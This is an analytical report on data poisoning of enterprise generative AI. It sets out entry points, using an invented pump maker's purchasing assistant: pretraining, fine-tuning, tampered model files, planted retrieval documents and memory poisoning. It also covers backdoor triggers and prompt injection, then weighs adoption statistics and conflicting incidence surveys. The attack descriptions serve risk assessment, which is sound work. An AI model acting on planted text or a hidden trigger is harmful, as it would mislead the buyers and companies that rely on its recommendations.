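# Data Poisoning and Enterprise Generative AI: How Large the Risk Is and How Often It Happens

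## What data poisoning is and where a company's AI tools can be poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that an AI system learns from, retrieves or remembers, so that the system behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the practice to research attacks on security software, one in 2006 on a system that learned to recognise computer worms and one in 2008 on a spam filter. Those programs each had one narrow job, whereas generative AI, which writes text or code on request, has more parts, and several of them take in outsiders' text every day. Companies now use such tools on their contracts, mail and orders.

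### The parts of a purchasing assistant

Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps gives its purchasing staff an AI assistant. They ask it which suppliers the company has approved, what a contract says about late delivery, or which of four quotes for steel seals is best. It can also draft the purchase order.

It is built on a base model, a large general language model that a specialist developer trained and that many other companies also use. In pretraining, the developer fed the model a huge quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusted it until it predicted the next word well. What the model learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that nobody can read like a document. The pump maker then fine-tuned the model, giving it a shorter round of training on a small chosen dataset of 4,000 old purchase requests and the decisions the company's buyers had made on them.

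None of this training covers this month's prices, so the assistant looks them up using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a store of contracts, catalogues and quotes for the passages closest in meaning to the buyer's question and adds them to the model's input. It compares meanings using embeddings, which represent each passage as a list of numbers. The assistant also has a memory, a file of notes it keeps between conversations ("plant 2 takes deliveries on Tuesdays only"). Add-ons connect it to e-mail and the ordering system, so its output can send a message or fill in an order.

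When a buyer types a question, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the retrieved passages, the notes from memory and the question into one long text, which the model then continues. Nothing in that text reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are only information. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses in applications built on language models to this lack of separation.

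### Where poison can get in

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into a model's pretraining data. Developers collect text from all over the internet because large models need so much of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and put up new content. A dishonest seal manufacturer could try this, but it would have little control over whether its text survived the developer's filters. If the text did survive, it would reach every company using the base model, and the pump maker would be one of thousands. The pump maker has almost no way to check for this, since few developers publish key details about their data sources.

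Far fewer people could contribute to the fine-tuning data, and only the pump maker suffers if one of them is dishonest. An employee or contractor who prepares the 4,000 examples could alter some. A supplier could also corrupt the data, less directly, if the old requests quote its e-mails and it knew that the company planned to train on them. Base-model developers also fine-tune their models, sometimes with examples and ratings gathered from large numbers of people, and an attacker could contribute corrupted ones. Planting corrupted examples in either kind of training text is called training-data poisoning, which is the oldest meaning of "data poisoning."

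Artifact poisoning means publishing a tampered model, dataset or add-on for others to download, and it can reach everyone who downloads the file. Suppose the pump maker's engineers also download a small free model from a public repository to sort invoices. The uploader, or someone who has stolen the uploader's password, controls what is in the file. They may have trained a harmful behaviour into the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such behaviour persisted after later fine-tuning or safety training. Or the file may carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as somebody loads the model.

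Within the company's own systems, the document store is the easiest place to reach. Staff upload files to it, and suppliers' quotes may go into it directly from the mailbox. If the assistant also searches the web, anyone with a website can publish text that it may retrieve. Planting documents in the store is called retrieval poisoning. It doesn't change the model's weights, it affects the buyers whose questions bring up the planted passage, and it stops when someone deletes the file. A single crafted document can be enough, as in Phantom, a research attack described by Vassilev and colleagues.

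An assistant's memory is unusual because the assistant writes it itself. In memory poisoning, an attacker only needs the assistant to read a planted sentence while it is working, such as one on a web page telling it to record a particular seal manufacturer as the company's preferred supplier. The false note affects one buyer, or a whole department if its members share the memory, and it influences later conversations until somebody finds it.

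### What an attacker might want

The crudest goal is to make the system worse at everything. In the 2008 spam-filter attack, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter that learned from it began to flag legitimate messages as spam. Companies tend to notice this damage because routine tests detect large drops in accuracy. Such an attack would sabotage the pump maker, but a supplier would gain little from it.

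A supplier would gain more from a targeted change, which alters only the answers to a few chosen questions. An assistant that is wrong only about one firm's seals will pass any test without questions about those seals. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular word or pattern. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers in 2017 with an attack called BadNets. They added a small patch to some of the training images and relabelled them, and the trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into their chosen class. For the purchasing assistant, the trigger could be an odd reference code at the foot of a quote. The attacker has to corrupt the training and later get the trigger in front of the model, but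 a supplier can do the second step through the quotes it already sends.

### A strict definition and a broad one

Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" to mean interfering with a model during its training stage. They call it data poisoning when the attacker controls part of the training data and model poisoning when the attacker tampers with the model itself. They classify planted documents as prompt injection, despite using the phrase "knowledge base poisoning", because they sort attacks by what the attacker controls. Someone who edits a document in a RAG store controls a resource that the model reads when it answers, not the training data.

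The broader usage owes much to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that ranks software risks. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covered pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding data, as well as malware inside shared models. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, a guide from a company that sells testing tools, says the scope has widened since 2023 from training alone to include retrieval. OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August with a new edition. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, from a security-training firm, the current entry covers corruption of data or model files that leaves the harm "baked in rather than injected at runtime", including in retrieval. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a software-security vendor's summary, puts attacks that persist in memory under prompt injection, though the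 broadest usage also counts them as poisoning.

These boundaries affect how many incidents get counted. Suppose the pump maker has five mishaps in a year, and nobody has tampered with its training data.

| Event | Data poisoning for Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP's 2026 entry, as HackerDNA and Invicti summarise it | Broadest usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier slips a document with a forged approval into the store | No | Yes | Yes |
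| The downloaded invoice model has tampered weights | No (model poisoning) | Yes | Yes |
| A web page plants a note in the assistant's memory | No | No (prompt injection) | Yes |
| A clerk uploads last year's price list by mistake | No | No | No |
| An intruder copies the contracts | No | No | No |

Depending on the definition, the company has suffered zero, two or three data poisonings. Even the count of two is uncertain, because OWASP has a separate supply-chain entry that covers third-party models, and HackerDNA mentions a poisoned wiki page under prompt injection. An analyst working from the same list could therefore classify both events under other categories and count none. The company might report all five events if a survey asked loosely about "compromised AI data".

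Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are hard to mount in the real world because they require control over training. The documented cases they list involve an early chatbot, an e-mail spam filter and a malware-classification service. Planting a document in a retrieval store requires much less control. A supplier whose quotes go into the store already has the access it needs, so anyone who counts retrieval poisoning should expect to find more attempts.

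Prompt injection is a related but distinct attack, in which a model follows instructions hidden in its input as if they came from its user. The effect usually ends with the session. An e-mail containing the words "rank this quote first" is an injection. The forged approval is poisoning but not injection, because it contains a false fact and no instruction. The two overlap when an injected instruction is stored. Invicti notes that an instruction that reaches persistent memory or a document store affects every later interaction that reads from there.

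The clerk's price list is ordinary bad data. It may cost the company more than any attack, but nobody intended the harm, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracies that no adversary caused. OWASP's broader 2025 entry listed unverified training data, and users who unknowingly feed in confidential material, alongside deliberate attacks, so anyone who builds a questionnaire from that list will count carelessness as poisoning.

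Copying the contracts is theft, which NIST calls a privacy compromise, whereas poisoning brings corrupted data into the company. Poisoning can also lead to theft, since a planted document may contain an instruction to e-mail the contracts to an outsider.

### Attempt, effect and harm

When the company finds the forged approval in the store, it has evidence that someone tried to poison the assistant, but not that the poison had any effect. The search software may never have picked the document, or the model may have given it no weight. To establish an effect, the company has to ask the assistant the same questions with and without the document and check whether the recommendation changes. It has to do this several times because a model's answers vary from run to run.

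Harm is a further step beyond an effect on the assistant's answer. If the assistant ranked the dishonest supplier first, a buyer who knew the firm might have ordered elsewhere and lost nothing, but a buyer who followed the advice and paid €18,000 more than the next quote was harmed. Proving that harm means tracing the purchase back to the assistant's answer. Laboratory experiments mostly measure effect rather than harm, because a test system has no customers to lose. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which a poisoned system does what the attacker intended.

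Exposure means the ways an attacker could reach the data that a company's AI depends on, whether or not anyone has tried. Incidence is the share of a defined group of organisations that suffered poisoning in a defined period. In a hypothetical group of 200 firms with assistants like the pump maker's, all take in outside documents, so all are exposed. Over a year, 40 find planted text, six can show that it changed answers, and one can show that it lost money as a result. A writer could truthfully say that data poisoning touches 100%, 20%, 3% or 0.5% of these firms, depending on which firms they count.

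Data and model poisoning ranks fifth on OWASP's 2026 list, but according to Invicti, practitioners' votes made up three quarters of the weight in that ranking. The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, which can show what kinds of failure people report but not what share of companies had one. Exposure is easier to establish because it depends on how many companies use these tools and what they connect them to.

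## How fast companies are adopting generative AI and what that exposes

Government surveys put the share of companies using AI at roughly a fifth to a third, while the best-known consultancy survey puts it at almost nine tenths. Both can be right because the surveys cover different companies and use different questions. Most of them count all kinds of AI, including software that forecasts demand or inspects photographs of parts, so the share using generative AI is smaller. A company's exposure to poisoning depends on what it has connected to the tool, which the surveys cover much less well.

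### What the statistical offices find

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses used AI in early May 2026. The Bureau's survey asks firms whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks, and the share had stayed between 17% and 20% since December. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% used AI, compared with under 20% of those with four or fewer. About 14% of retailers used it, compared with 39.7% of firms in the information sector.

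*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, uses a survey with a sample of 1.2 million businesses, of which about 117,000, or around 10%, responded. Weighting can correct for differences in size and sector, but not for firms that use AI being more or less willing to respond.

In the European Union, 20% of enterprises with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year before, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI* (2025). About 9% used AI to generate text, speech or code, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, which is based on the same official statistics. The nearest equivalent figure for 2021 is the 1% that used AI to generate written or spoken language, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024).

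The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that 35% of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026, and that 18% used large language models. About 38,600 businesses answered the survey, a response rate of 26.7%. It excludes finance and insurance, one of the heavier users of AI in the American data. Including firms with fewer than 10 employees, about 25% used AI in December 2025, according to ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026).

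The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2026) found that 20.2% of firms in its mostly rich member countries used AI in 2025. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, reports from the same data that 52% of large firms used AI, compared with 17.4% of small ones.

### Why consultancies get much higher figures

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 89% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. That figure is a share of respondents, not of companies. The sample was 1,719 people in 97 countries who answered online in May and June 2026, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, as the trade magazine IDM notes in *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Of the roughly 1,500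 who used AI in their own jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025 and 70% used generative AI in at least one function. Bloomberg Government's *AI Business Boom Includes Performance Woes, Stanford Index Shows* (2026) adds that the 88% was up ten points from 2024. McKinsey's own survey figure rose from 78% to 88% over the same period. The index collates other people's surveys, so its 88% is very probably McKinsey's result rather than independent evidence for it.

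Part of the gap between 20% and 89% comes from how surveys weight firms of different sizes. If nine firms have 10 employees each, a tenth has 910, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 91% of employees work for a firm that does. Employment in the US is similarly concentrated. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and 56% of employment. It compares the Census figure of 18% for the end of 2025 with 78% from a Federal Reserve survey of executives in November 2025, which weights each firm by its number of employees. Based on the same survey, 54% of the workforce is at firms using large language models.

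Allen thinks these differences in sampling and weighting are probably the main reason the surveys disagree, but they can't explain all of the disagreement. Bonney and colleagues also weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the result only from 18% to 32%. That leaves a 46-point gap between two American surveys taken at about the same time and weighted in the same way.

The rest of the gap must come from who answers and how they interpret the question. Allen suggests that executives may know more about their firms than whoever opens the Census questionnaire, where 10–11% of respondents answer "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use to show that they are making the firm more efficient, while Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use. British figures differ in the same way. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in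 which 71% of UK firms used AI, about double its own figure of 35%.

Small changes in the wording of survey questions have a large effect on measured AI adoption. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded those that used it only to draft e-mails or do their accounts. It then began asking about "any business function". The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, records 10% adoption under the old question in September 2025 and 17.3% under the new one in November, so the increase should not be read as two months of growth.

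Adoption figures also depend on how a survey recruits its respondents. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) found that 61% of the small and medium-sized firms surveyed used AI. The 2,018 respondents were customers of online platforms such as Amazon, Rakuten and Wolt, which passed on the questionnaire, and the OECD warns that they do not represent small firms in general. The official figures for 2025 were lower, at 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report*.

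### The trend since 2023

These surveys disagree about the level but all of them have risen.

| Who was counted | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (autumn) | 5.4% (February) | 10% (September) | question dropped | Fortune, EIG |
| US firms, AI in any business function | not asked | not asked | 17.3% (November) | 19.8% (May) | EIG, U.S. Census Bureau |
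| EU firms with 10 or more employees | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20% | no figure yet | The Sofia Globe |
| UK firms with 10 or more employees | 12% (September) | | | 35% (June) | ONS |
| British Chambers of Commerce survey | 23% | 25% | 35% | 54% | IT Brief UK |
| McKinsey survey | 55% | 78% | 88% | 89% | Tinkoff and colleagues |

The two earliest American adoption figures come from Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024). IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that 94% of respondents to a 2026 survey by the British Chambers of Commerce, a business lobby, were small and medium-sized firms. The survey's adoption figure was still well above the official one.

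By official measures, the share of firms using AI rose to between 2.5 and 3 times its earlier level in two to three years. Among American firms with fewer than 20 employees, however, the share did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026. In McKinsey's surveys, adoption is already near its maximum, and the growth is now in heavier use. 44% of respondents report scaling AI across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier.

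### What companies have built

A firm that pays for a chatbot and one that has linked a model to its mailbox and ordering system are exposed to poisoning differently, but each counts once in the adoption figures. The most useful official breakdown comes from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose contractors telephoned 3,500 firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025. Only 16% used AI, and 85% of those used it to process or generate text.

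Of the firms using text AI, 71% had bought external software or ready-to-use systems, 14% had developed theirs in-house or adapted existing software, and 9% had paid someone else to develop it. One very small retailer told the interviewers, "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own." Bianchini and colleagues found a similar pattern among the platform customers, where 76% of the AI users relied on simple off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks.

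Knowing that a company bought a tool doesn't tell you what data the tool can read. A company can buy an assistant off the shelf and connect it to ten years of contracts the next day. The pump maker could fairly describe its purchasing assistant as purchased, because somebody else trained the base model, or as adapted in-house, because its own staff fine-tuned the model and connected the document store. The survey would record only one of these descriptions.

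**Document search and memory.** Neither DSIT's list of technologies nor the ONS's includes document search or assistants that keep notes between conversations, so the evidence on their use is indirect. Bonney and colleagues report that firms whose workers use generative AI most often use it for writing or editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Workers use AI in 23% of American firms, so perhaps one firm in ten has staff who put documents through it. In many of those firms, staff will just be pasting a document into a chat window, which leaves no lasting store to poison. In McKinsey's sample, which leans towards large companies, 11% of respondents said their organisations were scaling AI agents in knowledge management, according to IDM. Much of that work presumably relies on a document store.

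DSIT's categories allow a rough estimate of how many firms have fine-tuned a model. Its in-house and outsourced groups together make up 23% of text-AI users, or about 3% of all the firms it surveyed. The share that has changed a language model's weights is probably lower still, because a firm that only linked a bought model to a folder of files would give the same answer.

**Models trained in-house.** Most models that firms train themselves are not generative. Machine learning, software that learns to make predictions from a firm's data, had the highest rate of in-house development in the DSIT survey, at 24%. Only a fifth of adopters used it, so that comes to less than 1% of firms. The share modifying open-source software may be larger. In Eurostat's 2021 survey, before ChatGPT, 22% of the EU firms using AI had their own staff modify open-source systems. These firms are the most exposed to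 artifact poisoning. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had built some software with AI coding tools instead of buying it, which need not involve training a model.

An AI agent plans and carries out several steps by itself, usually through add-ons that connect it to other software. In the DSIT survey, 7% of adopters used one, or about 1% of all firms, though few of the people DSIT's contractors later interviewed had heard the term. A year later, 40% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27%. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. Stanford HAI found single-digit deployment in nearly every function, which is consistent with McKinsey's totals because those count organisations that are scaling agents in only one function.

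Agents can also remove the human checks that limit the harm from a successful poisoning. Two thirds of British adopters told DSIT that people did significant checking of their AI's output. A buyer who checks a recommendation can stop a planted document from costing the company money, but not if an agent reads the document and places the order itself.

**Use without approval.** DSIT acknowledges that its survey misses AI that staff use on their own initiative, because its contractors interviewed the person in charge of technology. In the Census data, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. So at least 5% of firms had staff using AI that the firm did not count. The true share is higher, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found firms that had adopted AI but whose workers did not use it. The ONS found a wider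 gap, as 55% of employees and 35% of businesses reported using AI. But its employee figure includes use for education, and most employees work for large firms, so some gap would appear even if managers knew about all their staff's AI use.

An employee using a private chatbot account exposes the company to any flaws in the chatbot's model and to any web pages it searches. The account probably can't read the company's document store, which limits the damage. But the security team doesn't know there is anything to check, and if the chatbot has a memory, the company can't inspect it.

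### One shared model against a thousand document stores

Adoption can raise exposure in two ways. When another company subscribes to a base model that thousands already use, one more company would suffer if someone corrupted the model's training data. The number of people who can corrupt that data stays the same, because the text came from the same web pages and contractors. When a company sets up a document store, gives an assistant a memory or installs an add-on, it creates a new place where someone could plant text.

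To illustrate the difference, assume an attacker has a 1% chance per year, an invented figure, of poisoning any given entry point, independently of the others. In the first arrangement, 1,000 firms all use one model and connect nothing to it, and the model's training data counts as a single entry point. In the second, each of 1,000 firms has its own document store, and the underlying model is assumed to be clean.

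| | 1,000 firms, one shared model | 1,000 firms, 1,000 separate stores |
|---|---|---|
| Entry points | 1 | 1,000 |
| Poisonings expected per year | 0.01 | 10 |
| Firms poisoned per year, on average | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a year passes with no poisoning | 99% | 0.004% |
| Firms hit by one poisoning | 1,000 | 1 |

The average number of victims is the same in both arrangements. With a shared model, 99 years in 100 pass without an incident on average, and in the remaining year every firm is a victim at once. With separate stores, between four and 17 firms have a problem in nearly every year, so the count of incidents is about a thousand times higher. Anyone who looks at ten years of records for the shared model will most likely find no incidents and may conclude that the model is safe.

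If adoption doubles to 2,000 firms, a poisoning of the shared model still happens once every hundred years on average, but it hits all 2,000. With 2,000 separate stores, there are 20 poisonings a year. The average number of victims doubles in both cases, but each firm still faces a 1% chance a year. Growing adoption alone should therefore increase the number of victims, even if attackers get no better and firms no more careless.

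A firm's own risk rises as it connects more things to its AI. The pump maker depends on a shared model and also has a document store, a memory and, say, one add-on. If each has a 1% chance of being poisoned in a year, the probability that at least one of the four is poisoned is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, almost four times the risk of a firm that only subscribes to the model. ONS data give a rough idea of how much of this extra connecting has happened. The average British adopter used 1.4 types of AI technology in late 2023 and 1.6 in June 2026, while the share of firms adopting rose from 12% to 35%. That works out to about 17 technologies in use per 100 firms at the start and 56 at the end, and nearly all of the increase came from new adopters. But the ONS counts types of technology rather than entry points, so a firm that adds a document store to a chatbot it already has would not change the average.

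The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. If 200 of the 1,000 firms install the same add-on, they share a risk, as users of a single model do, and one password stolen from the add-on's publisher could affect all 200. A web page that a thousand assistants retrieve creates the same kind of shared risk. The claim that new users add no way into the training data is also wrong where a developer fine-tunes on ratings from the public. A popular model is also a more attractive target. If doubling the number of users led attackers to try twice as hard, and the chance of poisoning rose from 1% to 2%, every existing customer's risk would double.

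However, the developer of a large model may be better at guarding data than its customers are, because it has specialists and a reputation to protect. Bianchini and colleagues found that 46% of the small and medium-sized firms they surveyed had minimal or no security measures and 22% had already suffered a digital security breach, even though these firms were comfortable enough with technology to sell online. If the developer's chance of being poisoned were 0.1% and the firms' chance stayed at 1%, the shared model would lead to an average of one victim a year and the separate stores to ten. Under those assumptions, a company that subscribes to a large model instead of training its own is safer, even though it has joined a bigger target.

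I think this is a good argument about models but only a partial one about documents. The developer also has the harder job, since it can't vet everyone who publishes online, while the pump maker knows who its suppliers are. More importantly, companies use the two together, buying a large provider's model and attaching their own document store to it. The provider can screen uploaded files for hidden instructions and control who may add to the store. But it can't know that the pump maker's quality department never approved a particular seal, so it would miss a forged approval in an ordinary-looking file.

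All of these totals are proportional to the invented 1% rate. At 0.1%, the thousand document stores would have one poisoning a year, and at 5% they would have 50. Experiments with planted documents measure how often an attack works once the text is in the store, but not how often anyone attempts one. Several surveys have tried to estimate that frequency by asking companies directly.

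## Surveys that say how many companies have been poisoned

Surveying companies is the most direct way to learn how often attackers poison their AI. A few surveys have reported rates from about 2% to 38%. The most quoted figure is 26%, from a poll of security managers in the UK and the US.

### The 26% figure

IO (2025), a compliance software company formerly called ISMS.online, announced in September 2025 that 26% of the organisations it surveyed had "fallen victim to AI data poisoning in the past year". The polling firm Censuswide questioned 3,001 security managers, 2,000 in the UK and 1,001 in the US, between 23 July and 7 August. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) gives the full results. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) noted that people had previously thought such attacks more theoretical than widespread.

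In a random sample of 3,001, a result of 26% would have a margin of error of only about 1.6 percentage points. The sample is large enough, but it is unclear how respondents understood the question and how carefully they answered it.

Respondents were asked which types of security incident, "if any", their business had experienced in the last 12 months, and chose from a list that included AI data poisoning. Muncaster prints the question without a definition of the term. The press release describes poisoning in the strict sense, as hackers corrupting the data that trains AI systems, but IO does not say whether respondents saw that description. A manager who took "poisoning" to mean any bad data in an AI tool could have ticked the box for something like the pump maker's out-of-date price list. A manager whose filters had blocked a suspicious file could also have ticked it, since "experienced"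 can cover a failed attempt.

If respondents did use the strict definition, the 26% result is hard to believe. A company can only have its own training data poisoned if it trains something, and Muncaster links the attacks to "homegrown" systems built on language models. In the British government's telephone survey, only about 3% of firms had developed or adapted a text model or paid someone to do it. Firms that employ security managers are larger and more technical than the average firm in that survey. But even if half of them train models, attackers would have had to corrupt the data of 52% of that half within a year to reach 26%.

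The other incidents on the list give a sense of scale.

| Incident in the last 12 months | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Data breach | 31% |
| Phishing | 30% |
| Malware infection | 29% |
| Cloud breach | 27% |
| AI data poisoning | 26% |
| Network intrusion | 24% |
| Social engineering | 21% |
| Deepfake or cloning | 20% |
| Ransomware | 19% |
| Supply chain compromise | 15% |

Respondents reported poisoning more often than ransomware, which is hard to overlook because the attacker demands money, and almost as often as phishing, at 30%. Nearly every company with e-mail receives phishing messages, so the 30% presumably counts only companies with incidents that respondents considered serious. If they judged poisoning by the same standard, a quarter of these firms had a serious case of it.

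Several other answers in the survey are hard to reconcile. 71% of respondents said their business had been fined over data protection in the past year, and 30% put the total at more than £250,000. Only 31% reported a data breach, yet 80% said that some data had been compromised. 61% said a security incident at a supplier had affected them, but only 15% selected "supply chain compromise". Some of this has innocent explanations, since a regulator can fine a company for breaking data protection rules even if no breach occurred, and a supplier's outage can disrupt a customer whose own systems are intact. Fines of over £250,000 at nearly a third of all firms are much harder to explain.

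The changes from the previous year are even odder. Muncaster reports that the share of organisations without a fine rose from 0% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, so every respondent in the earlier survey claimed to have paid one. Reports of authentication breaches rose from 2% to 20%, and complaints about having too many separate IT tools rose from 1% to 35%. Companies don't change that quickly, so a change in the question format or the mix of respondents is a likelier cause, and either would also affect the poisoning answers.

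IO also has a commercial interest in the result. Its software helps companies comply with standards such as ISO 42001, which covers the management of AI, and its chief executive recommended adopting that standard in the press release that announced the 26%. A sponsor usually has a say in which incidents a survey lists and decides which result becomes the headline, though this is no reason to think that Censuswide, a member of the British Polling Council, misreported anything. IO gives no poisoning figure for 2024 and does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, so the 26% can't show whether poisoning is becoming more common.

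### About 2% of breached companies

The technology company IBM publishes an annual study of data breaches, carried out by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon studied 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025, and interviewed 3,470 people with first-hand knowledge of the breaches. IBM also sells security products, and security teams use the study to justify their budgets, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). But interviews with people who spent months cleaning up a breach are better evidence than a survey in which respondents tick a list of possible incidents.

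Of the 600 organisations, 13% reported a security incident on an AI model or application that led to a breach. IBM breaks those incidents down by type, and an organisation could name more than one. Compromised apps, plug-ins and other parts of the AI supply chain were the most common type, at 30%. Model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, accounted for 24%, and model evasion, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to make it err, for 21%. Prompt injection accounted for 17% and data poisoning for 15%.

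The share for poisoning applies only to the organisations with an AI incident, so it takes three steps to turn it into a share of the sample:

- 13% of 600 organisations is 78.
- 15% of 78 is 11.7, or about 12.
- 12 out of 600 is 2%.

Since IBM rounds its percentages, the real count could be 11 or 13. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3.5% because of chance alone. Another 48 organisations (8%) were unsure whether their breach had involved an AI incident. If all 48 had one, and poisoning was as common among them as among those that reported an incident, there would be seven more cases and the rate would be about 3%.

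This is 2% of companies that had already had a breach, so the rate for companies in general could be higher or lower. It would be lower if breached companies are worse defended than others or more attractive to attackers. It could be higher because a poisoned assistant need not expose any records. If a forged approval led the pump maker to buy poor seals for six months, no customer data would leak and the company would not enter the study. The 13% also leaves out incidents involving AI tools that staff used without approval. Such incidents occurred at 20% of the organisations, and IBM does not say how many involved poisoning.

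The two surveys are very hard to reconcile. Suppose that the 31% of IO's respondents who reported a data breach resemble IBM's organisations, so that 2% of them suffered poisoning. They would make up only 0.6% of all IO's respondents. To reach IO's 26%, the other 25.4 points would have to come from the 69% of companies without a breach. That would mean 37% of those companies were poisoned, about 18 times the rate among companies with a breach. The contradiction is a little weaker than this, because IBM counted only AI incidents that led to a breach and may have missed harmless poisonings at the same firms, but it would take a great many of those to close the gap.

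IBM's next study covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The share with an AI-related breach rose from 13% to 21%, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). That is about 126 organisations, up from 78. IBM gives no share for data poisoning in its announcement, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), or in its article on the findings. Baker Donelson mentions poisoning only as one of the costliest kinds of attack on AI.

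The published figures give a rough upper limit for poisoning. The most common causes were compromised apps, plug-ins and APIs, and badly configured cloud systems, each accounting for 27%. If poisoning was on the same list, it affected at most 34 of the 126 organisations, or just under 6% of the whole sample. If its share stayed at 15%, the count would be 19, or about 3%.

The number of poisonings may have grown, but that would not show that a company with AI is at greater risk than before. AI-related breaches rose by about 60% between the two studies, but the share of EU companies using AI also rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, so much of the increase in breaches could reflect more companies having AI to attack. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that many of these breaches came from ordinary weaknesses around the model, such as cloud misconfiguration,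 and that 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper controls on who could access their AI.

### How wrong answers inflate a rare event

Mistaken answers could help explain the gap between 2% and 26%. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 companies, attackers have poisoned 20, or 2%, and all 20 know it and say yes. A quarter of the other 980, or 245 companies, also say yes because they misread the question, counted a blocked attempt or answered too quickly. The result would be 265 reported poisonings, or 26.5%, which is almost exactly what IO found, but only about one in 13 of those companies would have been poisoned.

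In general, if *p* is the true share of poisoned companies, *s* is the share of those that say yes, and *f* is the share of the others that say yes by mistake, then

reported share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Wrong answers inflate survey estimates most when the event is rare. Suppose 10% of respondents answer incorrectly, whether the true answer is yes or no. If 60% of companies have had a phishing incident, the survey reports 58%, because the false yeses and false noes nearly cancel out. If 2% have suffered poisoning, the same survey reports 11.6%, because almost all respondents work at companies that haven't been poisoned, and their only possible mistake is a false yes. Surveying 30,000 people instead of 3,000 doesn't help if the same share misread the question.

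A false-yes rate of a quarter is high, but the answers about fines suggest that IO's survey could have had one. IBM's interviewers also let people say they were unsure, and 8% did, whereas someone given a list of incidents can only tick poisoning or leave it blank.

Undetected poisoning, by contrast, makes survey figures too low. If attackers had poisoned 20% of companies and only one in ten victims had noticed, a survey would report 2% even if every respondent answered honestly and carefully. IBM's result is therefore compatible with a much higher true rate, particularly since attackers who plant false text usually want it to go unnoticed. Evidence also suggests that many companies couldn't tell whether they had been poisoned. In a survey by the network-equipment maker Cisco (2025), only 45% of respondents felt that their organisation had the people and skills for a thorough security assessment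 of its AI, and 41% lacked mature controls on the data used to train models. Although 86% of IO's respondents said they felt prepared to detect, resist and recover from poisoning, a company that has never found any would feel equally prepared whether or not its defences worked.

Undetected cases do not rescue the 26%, however. A manager can't knowingly report a poisoning that nobody has noticed, so hidden cases can only pull an honest survey below the truth. If attackers really had poisoned 26% of companies and some of the victims didn't know, careful respondents would have produced a lower figure. Very different situations can all give the answer that IO published:

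| Companies truly poisoned | Share of those that say yes | Share of the others that say yes by mistake | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none to ask | 26% | 26% |
| 2% | 100% | 24.5% | 26% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |
| 26% | 100% | 0% | 26% |
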